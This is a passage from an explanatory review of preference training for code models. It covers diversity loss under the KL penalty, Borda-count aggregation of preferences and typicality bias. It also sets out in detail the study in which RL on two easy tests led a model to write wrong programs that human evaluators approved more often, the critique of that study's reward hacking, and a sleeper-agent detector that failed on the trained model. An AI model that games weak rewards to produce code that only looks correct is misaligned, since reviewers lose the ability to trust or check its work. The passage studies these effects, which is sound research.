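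Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), equals the cross-entropy between the trained model π and the reference model π_ref, minus the entropy of π. The cross-entropy term keeps outputs close to what the reference model would write, and the entropy term rewards variety. A single coefficient, beta, controls both, so lowering it to let the model move away from the reference also weakens the reward for variety. They propose a training loss that weights the two terms separately.

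Calling the penalty the cause is a little misleading, however, because it still preserves some variety, though only a little when beta is small. A small beta also helps suppress broken code. If 95 per cent of judges prefer a working program to a broken one, and the two were equally likely before training, a beta of 1 would leave the broken one in 5 per cent of outputs. A beta of 0.1 would practically eliminate it. But the formula suppresses an unpopular style in the same way as an unpopular bug.

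The effect on problem-solving depends on whether the majority's approach works. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60 per cent of preferred answers use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the solution. If the reference model is equally likely to use either approach and beta is 0.1, the optimal model would try coordinates in 1.7 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts uses coordinates would then be 16 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for a model that still chose evenly between the two approaches.

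Their experiments with a small Mistral model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but models that gave more varied answers did better on hard problems when allowed many attempts. They trained the models on general conversation and reasoning data and tested them on chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Some of the chat prompts concerned programming, but a language model graded the answers, and no experiment ran generated code against tests.

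### Hidden context and the Borda count

In practice, p depends on who the judges are and what they know, which the examples so far have left out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context might be the annotator's identity, the instructions they received, or a lapse of attention. With code, it could be whether the judge ran the program.

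They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines judgments from different hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to the alternatives:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ P(a beats b)

Here A is the set of outputs, |A| is its size, and the sum runs over every b in A. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any output, the fitted rewards rank the outputs in exactly this order.

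With only two outputs, the one the majority prefers has the higher Borda count, but with three or more, another output can score higher. Suppose judges compare a compact program, a longer conventional one, and a cluttered copy of the conventional one. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent dislike compact code, so they rank the conventional program first, its cluttered copy second, and the compact program last. The compact program gets 60 per cent of the vote against each of the others. The conventional program gets 40 per cent against the compact one and 100 per cent against its cluttered copy. Its average is therefore 70 per cent, which gives it a higher Borda count than the compact program, whose average is 60.

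Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these votes gives the conventional program a reward about 0.3 higher than the compact one. With a beta of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal model writes the conventional program about 95 per cent of the time, although most judges prefer the compact one. The model almost never writes the cluttered copy, but including that copy in the comparisons determined which program got the highest reward. The model's final style can therefore depend on which weaker alternatives the developers included.

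Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes it from the chatbot's answers. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant. The same can happen with a bug that wipes some users' data and doesn't affect the rest. If 70 per cent of judges slightly prefer the program containing the bug and 30 per cent would suffer badly from it, the labels record only the 70 to 30 split.

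Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each output from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every output, independently for each one. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but a hidden bug doesn't, because it affects judgments of only one program, and only among judges who notice it.

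They tested the theory on artificial data, where the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count. They also tested it on Anthropic's conversational preference data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. They did not test code. A developer who mixed labels for readability with labels for security would create the same kind of hidden context, but how strongly it would affect the programs is unknown.

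### Typicality bias

Neither analysis explains why judges would lean one way when two programs are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They connect it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to process. If they are right, judges choosing between equally good outputs will tend to favour whatever the model already writes most often.

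They express the idea by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first part is the output's real usefulness, and α measures how strongly judges favour text that the reference model finds probable. Putting this reward into the optimal-model formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally useful outputs, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities, and its exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. In a hypothetical case, the reference model writes a familiar correct program 80 per cent of the time and an unusual correct one 20 per cent of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the familiar program's share rises to 94 per cent. The bias is very slight at this α, since judges would choose the familiar program only 53 times in 100.

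*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in real data using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

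This is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but the estimates shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. The formula also assumes that familiarity is measured with the model from which preference training starts, which is usually a fine-tuned model rather than the one used for the estimates. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for clearer or more complete text.

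The paper also tracks one family of models, Tulu 3, through its training. With ordinary prompts, its diversity score fell from 22.5 per cent for the pretrained model to 5.3 per cent after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before DPO, accounted for part of the fall. But fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. This fits the theory, because a model that perfectly imitates examples split 60 to 40 between two styles produces those styles in the same proportion.

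AI judges may share the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. In its own experiments, post-training (the stages that follow pretraining) made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed which text they preferred as judges.

None of this work tested typicality bias on programs. *Verbalized Sampling* covers creative writing, dialogue, factual questions and synthetic mathematics problems. The bias could affect code differently, because familiar code may be more likely to work. Chen and colleagues found that the Codex sample in which the model had the highest average confidence passed the tests more often than a random sample did. A judge who favours typical code may therefore choose correctly more often than chance. The bias does harm when the typical program contains a common mistake, as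 the familiar `max_run` does.

### Limits of the derivation

The two-output formula describes a model that has fully optimised the objective, but real training stops earlier. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO at a beta of 0.1 and sampled 128 solutions per mathematics problem. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the solutions repeated an earlier one. A fully optimised model would have repeated itself far more often.

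Collapse comes much closer to the theoretical extreme when the output is a single choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts with several equally good options, more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the model's preference for that option exceeded a million to one. The paper attributes the effect to instruction-following post-training, but it does not separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning, and its prompts did not ask for code. A program involves hundreds of small choices, so even if a model makes most of them the same way every time, the rest can still produce different programs.

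The derivation also lets every output have its own reward, while a real reward model is a network that responds to features such as comments, length or the use of a loop. Two programs that it scores equally keep their original odds relative to each other, however small beta is. A reward for short functions could therefore leave many different short functions in use. But a feature that judges slightly prefer gives an advantage to every program that has it, and these advantages can add up. If a program has three features that each win 60 per cent of comparisons on their own, and their rewards add, it would win 77 per cent against a program with none of them. At a beta of 0.1, that corresponds to odds of about 190,000 to 1.

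The reward model may never learn what share of judges preferred each program. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so each recorded preference is unanimous. A reward model can recover a 60 to 40 split only by learning from many similar pairs. If it memorises the labels instead, the fitted difference in reward keeps growing, and the optimal model stops producing the losing program, whatever the value of beta. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimal model in the same way as dividing beta by ten.

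Disagreement between judges may be noise. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in the conversational data they used, and that much of this is probably random error. If judges share the same standard but sometimes slip, favouring the majority removes their mistakes. The experts whom Mokhova and colleagues studied may have had genuinely different tastes in comments, in which case favouring the majority suppresses a legitimate preference. When code has a hidden bug, the minority may be the judges who looked more carefully. A reward model trained only on the judges' choices receives the same 70 to 30 split in each case. If developers start another round of training from the resulting model, the majority's advantage can grow again.

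## Whether training for approval produces code that only looks correct

When most judges miss a bug, the training objective favours the program that contains it. This is a calculation about hypothetical judges and a fully optimised model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) reports the main experiment on whether training makes wrong programs harder for people to recognise. Programmers approved more of the model's programs after training, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. But the reward for code came from tests rather than from people, and other researchers later found faults in the training set-up.

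### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish between correctness, human approval and the training reward. The reward is an automatic stand-in for approval, because asking a person about every output sampled during training would cost too much. If a model exploits only the reward, people can still notice its bad outputs and reject them. But the researchers worried that a reward built to imitate human judgment would miss the same errors people miss, so people would also approve the bad outputs of a model that learned to exploit it. For example, `max_run` would earn the full reward if tested on two lists that each contain a positive number, and a person who tried similar lists would approve it despite its bug.

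The researchers used reward models learned from people for a second task, answering questions about long stories, but had too few human verdicts to train one for programming. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and to 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more programs sampled from the starting model passed it. This is a test-based reward, although the paper calls the whole procedure RLHF.

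The problems came from APPS, an algorithmic programming benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The stand-in's two simple tests predicted an evaluator's verdicts nearly as well as another evaluator's verdicts did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than full correctness did (0.49). But the tests reflect only how people test programs. Comments, variable names and tidy structure can sway a person comparing two programs, but they don't affect this reward.

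The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. The researchers then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems, using the two-test reward.

### The human study

The study compared the two models on 250 problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers had hired 20 people, given each of them ten practice programs, and dropped those who appeared to be copying answers from ChatGPT or who wrote careless tests. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run tests. No evaluator knew which model had written a program or saw the same problem twice.

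Evaluators rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and any rating above 50 counted as approval. A correct verdict earned $9 with full confidence (0 or 100) and $4 with partial confidence (25 or 75). A wrong verdict earned $1 with full confidence and $2 with partial confidence, and "unsure" (50) always earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty but only $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. Approval and rejection paid equally, so the payments shouldn't have biased the verdicts themselves.

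Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent they would get by tossing a coin. The share of wrong programs they judged correct (the false positive rate) rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

Evaluators can err by approving a faulty program or by rejecting a working one. After training, their approval and error rates rose by almost exactly the same amount, while the programs' correctness barely changed. Nearly all the additional errors must therefore have been approvals of faulty programs. Evaluators mostly made these additional approvals with 75 per cent confidence rather than certainty.

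The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the starting model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model. Both averages are close to the ten-minute limit, so the evaluators might have caught more of the wrong programs if they had had more time.

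The samples are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Error rates rose for nine of the ten evaluators. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers' test of the average rise gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. They calculated the false positive rate only on problems that both models got wrong, and their sampling plan implies roughly a hundred of these. With a hundred independent verdicts per model, the margin of error on the 18.3-point rise in that rate would be about plus or minus 13 points. None of these calculations accounts for how results might vary between training runs with the same reward.

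### How wrong programs passed inspection

In one of the published examples, every element of an array is 1 or −1, and each query gives a range of positions. The program should print 1 if the whole array can be rearranged so that the elements in that range add up to zero, and 0 if it can't. This is possible exactly when the range has an even length and the array contains enough 1s and −1s to fill half the range with each.

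The starting model's program sorts the array and then calls a short helper function, `check`, which adds only the first and last elements of the range. For the array −1, 1, 1 and a range covering all three elements, the program prints 1, although three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can never add to zero. Wen and colleagues report that the separate function made the mistake easy to find. The program passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests for the problem.

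The trained model's program has no helper functions. It sorts the queries by where their ranges end, keeps a running total of the array, and answers the queries inside nested loops. It also maintains a counter that it never uses. The evaluator could not judge the program by reading it and relied on tests instead. The program passed all of those tests but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, less than half as many as the program that was easy to reject.

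Yet a very small test would have exposed the error. As printed in the paper, the program outputs 0 for every range that includes the last element, but for the array 1, −1 and a range covering both elements, the right answer is 1. An evaluator could easily miss this because 0 is correct for every range of odd length, so approval depended on which few inputs the evaluator happened to try.

In another example, the trained model's program passed four tests written by the evaluator, who then declared it correct with full confidence. It passed 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program had passed none. The paper gives APPS test results for four examples. The trained model's program passed fewer tests than the starting model's in two of them (26.8 against 58.3 per cent, and 32.6 against 58.1) and more in the other two (26.8 against 0, and 44.7 against 34.2).

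A program that passes more tests may be harder to reject simply because it is closer to being right, whereas one that passes fewer tests and still wins approval has become both worse and more convincing. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples can't show which outcome was more common.

Measurements of the wrong programs as a group fit the array example. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions than the starting model's and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program that rises with each branch and loop. The researchers argue that evaluators who could not follow the logic fell back on simple tests, which these programs tended to pass.

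The trained model also avoided some of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked back at the one or two customers before the current one, even at the front of the queue, where there are none. Evaluators spotted this at once. According to the paper, the lookup would crash the program, but in Python a negative position counts from the end of the list, so the program would read the bill of a customer at the back of the queue. Either way, the evaluators were right to distrust it. The trained model's program checked that a position existed before looking two places back. It passed all five of the evaluator's tests but was still incorrect.

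### What a reward based on two tests can do

Training with a weak set of tests can make wrong programs harder to recognise even if the model learns nothing about people. Suppose that on a given problem, 30 per cent of the starting model's programs are correct, 20 per cent are wrong but pass the two simplest tests, and 50 per cent fail at least one of those tests. Correct programs earn the same reward as wrong ones that pass the simple tests, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 2. With a beta of 0.1, the programs that fail almost disappear. The optimal model writes correct programs 60 per cent of the time and wrong ones that pass the simple tests 40 per cent of the time.

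Correctness doubles in this example, but an evaluator who relied on the two tests would no longer catch any wrong programs. Only 20 of every 70 wrong programs passed those tests before training, and every wrong program passes them afterwards.

The rise in false positives is therefore expected when training on two easy tests. It is more surprising that correctness stayed flat, because filtering out the failures should have raised it. This may be because training changes a network's general tendencies as well as its answers to individual problems. On a hard problem, nearly every program that earns the reward is wrong, and PPO reinforces whatever those programs have in common, such as handling only small inputs.

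Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter reward, which was 1 only if a program passed all the APPS tests, and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. The evaluators' confidence also matched the quality of the programs better. This control run shows that the researchers' version of PPO could improve the model when the reward was accurate, so the gaps in the two-test reward are the most likely cause of the extra false positives.

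The researchers call the effect "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not ask for it, although "mislead" in the paper's title can suggest that the model was trying to deceive. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive. In one such case, other researchers had built a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs by a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write bad code when a trigger appears in the prompt. When the researchers tried a similar detector on the model trained with the two-test reward, it did little better than guessing.

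The researchers conclude that detection methods tested on deliberately built deception may not work on deception that emerges on its own. But ordinary error would explain the result just as well. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of writing code, and the switch may leave a trace in its internal activity. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may have no internal sign of the mistake for a detector to find.

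### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment's set-up may have produced much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed odd behaviour when they reran its published code. They posted a first version of their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and ICLR included it in its 2026 blog posts. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgments in a normal way.

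The worst faults were in the story questions. The model received only the opening of each story, which Chandna and colleagues estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues reran this training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

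They then fixed the set-up for one of the two reward models, which was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena). They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

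Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but a further run casts doubt on this. They cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. If the missing text were the whole cause, the reward hacking should have returned. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so this run did not meet their definition of reward hacking, which requires the reward to rise while accuracy falls. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference. Their definition is also narrow, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance is still raising its score without doing the task any better.

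Their evidence on programming comes from reading the published code and checking the data. The training program cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened between 30 and 35 per cent of them. In APPS problems such as the array example, the input format comes after the story, so the cut can remove details a solution needs. The model's own programs were also limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit rewarded dense code, because a program that breaks off in the middle fails its tests. Incomplete descriptions might also have encouraged needlessly complicated programs that tried to cover cases the model could only guess at.

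If they are right, the limits could explain why the trained model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, which helped fool evaluators. But they did not retrain the code model without the limits or show any programs to evaluators. They did test the starting model, which solved 35 per cent of the problems, similar to the original result. They also say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect on programming.

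### The original researchers' reply

In the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team replies that they deliberately used a flawed reward to study what happens when supervision is imperfect. They did not intend the effect on human evaluators, and they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. They argue that using an exploitable reward does not mean the experiment deliberately produced bad behaviour, since ordinary reward models can be exploited too.

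They defend the missing stories as a realistic handicap, because people judging answers under time pressure can't check long documents either. For programming, they meant to simulate people who have time to write only a few tests. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford long inputs, although the leading laboratories may be able to. They also agree that measuring how details such as truncation affect whether people are deceived would be useful.

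The reward is easier to defend for code than for stories. Wen and colleagues describe the two-test reward, explain how they derived it from the pilot study, and report how well it matched the evaluators. But their paper presents the procedure as standard RLHF and does not mention the truncation, which cut off the end of a problem before the model read it. Such truncation may be common in training software, but unlike a shortage of time to write tests, it has nothing to do with human judgment.

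### What remains for code

The control run is the best evidence that truncation did not cause the whole effect. That run presumably used the same limits on descriptions and programs, yet its false positives rose much less. If the limits were the same, they can't by themselves explain the difference between the runs.

The cut-off descriptions could still have made the effect larger. When a description is incomplete, the model can rarely write a program that passes every test, but it may guess well enough to pass the two simplest. A reward based on those two tests reinforces such a guess, while a reward based on all the tests does not. The size of the effect with complete descriptions is therefore unknown.

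The array example doesn't fit well with the idea that the length limit led to unreadable code, because the trained model's program is longer than the starting model's (24 lines compared with 16). One example can't rule the explanation out, especially for problems with long solutions, where each extra function brings a program closer to the limit.

After the critique, the remaining finding is that training a model to pass a few easy tests can lead it to write wrong programs that also pass the few easy tests a person would write. The arithmetic predicts this, and the human study, though small, and the control run both support it. Whenever a developer rewards a model with the same kind of checks that reviewers later use on its work, the reviewers will tend to miss whatever the reward missed.

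The models in use now are far stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they would write fewer wrong programs, but the remaining ones would be no easier to catch. If a model starts with 90 per cent correct programs, 5 per cent wrong ones that pass the simple tests and 5 per cent that fail them, the same calculation leaves about 5 per cent of its programs wrong after training, and all of those would pass the simple tests.

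The experiment does not show that people's taste for polished code leads to wrong programs. The reward did not depend on how a program looked, so the loss of readability was a side effect. A judge who preferred clear code would probably have rated these programs lower. Only the story questions in the study used rewards learned from people, and the critique weakens those results the most.

Training on the choices of people who like clear structure might even help reviewers catch mistakes. In the array example, the helper function made the program easier to read and its fault easier to find. But the same training could also teach a model to add reassuring comments to faulty code.

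A direct test would require training a code model with complete problem descriptions and a reward model learned from programmers' choices, then asking other programmers to find the faults in its wrong programs. No such experiment appears to have been published. Wen and colleagues have published their trained code model on Hugging Face under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so other researchers could repeat the human study with more evaluators and more time per program. But they would need to train new models to measure the effect of truncation or of a reward learned from people.

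## Rewards from tests and rewards from people

A developer who can run generated code can use tests instead of human judgment to choose the preferred program. How much this helps depends on the tests. Wen and colleagues' model improved when the reward required passing all of them, but hardly at all when it required passing only the two simplest. Even a full set of tests doesn't measure many of the things people want from code. The earliest experiment on preference training and code used no tests in the reward and almost no code in the preference data.

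In 2022, Bai and colleagues gave code models conversational training based on human preferences. They had never asked the annotators to test the models' programming, and assumed that most annotators knew little about programming. The training lowered HumanEval scores for the smaller models and raised them for the larger ones.

The researchers worried that the gain would depend on how they sampled the programs, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they tried five temperatures, each with and without a cut-off for the least likely tokens, and kept the best result for each k. The trained model did better than the untrained one at every k from 1 to 100.

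The gain was modest, however. When the researchers put a couple of code examples in front of each problem, the untrained model scored a little higher than the trained one. The training therefore probably made the model's existing ability easier to use without adding much to it. When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model's own code worse, the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

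### Preference pairs labelled by tests

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, replace the annotator with tests written by GPT-4. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a programming request and writes a reference solution and a set of tests. The researchers keep the tests only if the reference solution passes them, which happened in 42 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on where the requests came from.
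2. The model in training writes 20 programs for the same request, or 50 for one set of less clearly worded requests.
3. The researchers discard programs that don't run at all and test the rest. A program that passes every test counts as preferred, and one that fails any test counts as rejected. If no program passes, they drop the request.
4. They train the model on the labelled programs, either with DPO on random pairs of a passing and a failing program, or with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO learns from single outputs labelled good or bad, so it can use every program even when most of them fail.

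The researchers tried this on six models already trained with SFT, using no more than 1,500 requests. They measured pass@1 on HumanEval, on MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and on versions of both with more tests. With KTO, each model's average rose by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Gains varied more on LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, where one model went from 14.0 to 25.8 per cent and another only from 21.9 to 22.3.

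The failing programs were an important part of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the passing programs alone, only two of the six improved. The source of the failures also mattered. In another experiment, they made failing programs by inserting errors into correct ones, such as swapping two arguments or shifting a loop by one step. All four models trained on these programs scored lower than before. A model may rarely make such errors itself, so learning to avoid them does little to reduce the mistakes it does make.

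Tests written by a language model still depend on its judgment of what the program should do. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the faulty `max_run` as its reference solution, along with a test that expects 0 for an all-negative list. The solution would pass the test, so the filter would keep both. Every correct program would then fail the test, and training would make the model less likely to write correct programs.

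### Tests that the model writes for itself

*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does without the stronger model and has the model in training write both the programs and the tests. This makes bad tests a bigger problem. When the researchers used a much larger model to check a dataset generated this way, only 48 per cent of the answers were correct.

For each request, the model writes several programs, each with a test, and the researchers run every program on every test. The preferred example pairs the program that passes the most tests with the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass. The rejected example pairs the easiest test that at least one program fails with whichever program failing that test passes the fewest tests overall.

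Suppose there are three programs and three tests. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 1, and program C passes none. No program passes test 3, perhaps because the test itself is wrong. The method treats program A with test 2 as preferred and program C with test 1 as rejected, and it never uses test 3.

Each training example consists of a program, a sentence stating that the program should satisfy the test, and the test. The program passes the test in the preferred example and fails it in the rejected one, so the label is always right about whether the program and its test agree, even if the test is based on a misreading of the request.

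The selection made the pairs more reliable, but many were still uninformative. According to the larger model's tests, the preferred program was right and the rejected one wrong in 36.9 per cent of selected pairs, up from 26.2 per cent without selection. The published accuracies imply that both programs were wrong in about 46 per cent of the selected pairs and both right in 15 per cent. The method preferred a wrong program to a right one in fewer than 2 per cent. Most of the bad pairs therefore weakened the training signal but did not reverse it.

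With DPO, StarCoder2-15B-Instruct rose from 72.0 to 74.4 per cent on HumanEval, about four more problems out of 164. The safeguards mattered more for preventing a decline. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model with KTO on self-labelled pairs, its HumanEval score fell to 62.8 per cent without the safeguards and rose to 73.8 per cent with them. On MBPP, however, DPO scored slightly higher without the safeguards (76.9 per cent) than with them (76.4 per cent).

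### Imitating good programs or comparing them with worse ones

Developers can train on labelled pairs with DPO, or use SFT on the preferred programs alone. Yin and colleagues compared DPO, SFT, and SFT followed by DPO on their six kinds of preference. Although their paper is about human preferences, the labels came from tests and software tools. For efficiency, for example, they paired the programs that needed the fewest processor instructions with those that needed the most, and for conciseness they paired the shortest programs with the longest.

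The results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model with the highest pass rate after training, look like this. All figures are percentages.

| Quality | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| Security | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 |
| Free of code smells | 82.1 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Efficiency | 80.8 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 |
| Low complexity | 30.0 | 96.2 | 63.2 | 97.6 |
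| Conciseness | 43.3 | 94.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

Correctness is pass@5 on 500 problems, and security is the score on a separate benchmark. The other rows show how many of the programs that passed all tests also had the quality named in the row. To count in the last three rows, a program had to beat the solution supplied with the problem.

Yin and colleagues had predicted that SFT would be enough for the first three qualities, where one can check that a solution is optimal. They expected DPO to help with the other three by moving probability to programs better than the preferred ones.

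The data support the prediction for SFT more clearly than for DPO. SFT did at least as well on correctness as the other two methods for all six models tested. Adding DPO after SFT raised the conciseness rate for all six models and the efficiency rate for five, but the complexity rate for only three. Most of these gains were a few points or less, while SFT alone had often added tens of points. DPO was predicted to add little to security, and it helped three models slightly and hurt three slightly.

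PLUM seems to contradict this, because there imitation helped little and comparison helped consistently. The most likely explanation is where the programs came from. Yin and colleagues took theirs from human programmers and from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, and trained models with at most 7 billion. Imitation could therefore teach the small models solutions they would rarely have found themselves. In PLUM the programs came from the model being trained, which could already write the good ones but still needed training to avoid the bad ones.

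A further PLUM experiment shows that training on comparisons works best when the programs compared are the model's own. One model's average score rose from 66.1 to 70.9 per cent with such pairs, but only to between 67.0 and 68.6 per cent with pairs from four other models.

This also matters when choosing between DPO and PPO. When DPO trains on stored pairs, it can make a wrong program more likely without testing it, whereas PPO and GRPO would soon test that program and give it a low reward. But Liu and colleagues note that critics find PPO unstable and sensitive to its settings. Their experiments left out PPO, as did those of Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, so the results show DPO's weaknesses on code but not how many of them PPO would avoid.

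### Correct but slow

A reward for passing tests treats all passing programs alike, including very slow ones. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences with 306 tasks, such as filtering a data file or sorting on a graphics processor, in six programming languages or dialects. Each task comes with a working but unoptimised baseline program and a faster one written by a human expert.

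They report two main rates. The correct-and-runnable rate is the percentage of tasks for which the model's program runs and passes all the tests. The faster-than-baseline rate is the percentage of all tasks for which the program does this and also takes less time than the baseline. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 1,413 other tasks, using different rewards:

| Reward | Correct and runnable (%) | Also faster than baseline (%) | Correct programs that are no faster (%) |
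|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 36.6 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| RLPF | 54.6 | 46.4 | 15.0 |

With the correctness-only reward, the model solved 153 of the 306 tasks, but 56 of its correct programs were no faster than the unoptimised baseline. Rewarding running time alone produced the same number of fast programs as rewarding correctness alone. Running time is only a useful measure when a program works, so this reward gives little guidance while most attempts fail.

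RLPF (reinforcement learning from performance feedback) combines the two. A failed attempt earns −0.05 if it contains no usable program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong result. A correct program always earns at least 0.15, so no failure can beat it. Beyond that minimum, its reward depends mainly on how much of the gap between the baseline and the expert it closes:

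share of gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

The share can't fall below 0 or exceed 1. A program also gets 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 and the model's program takes 4, the model's program closes 6/8 of the gap and earns 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. A correct program that takes 12 seconds earns 0.15.

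The rise in correctness from 50.0 to 54.6 per cent is weak evidence that RLPF produces more working programs, because Jing and colleagues trained only one model with each reward. Their other runs suggest that chance strongly affects the results. Correctness fell to 39.9 per cent when they removed only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, a surprisingly large drop for such a small bonus. It fell to 39.5 per cent when they removed the graded rewards for failed programs, but the correctness-only run also lacked those rewards and reached 50.0 per cent.

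The effect on speed is more convincing because it appears in every run. In the six runs whose reward included running time, 15 to 22 per cent of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 37 per cent in the correctness-only run. On a different benchmark, the RLPF model's programs were only 3.9 per cent faster than the untrained model's, so most of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of task.

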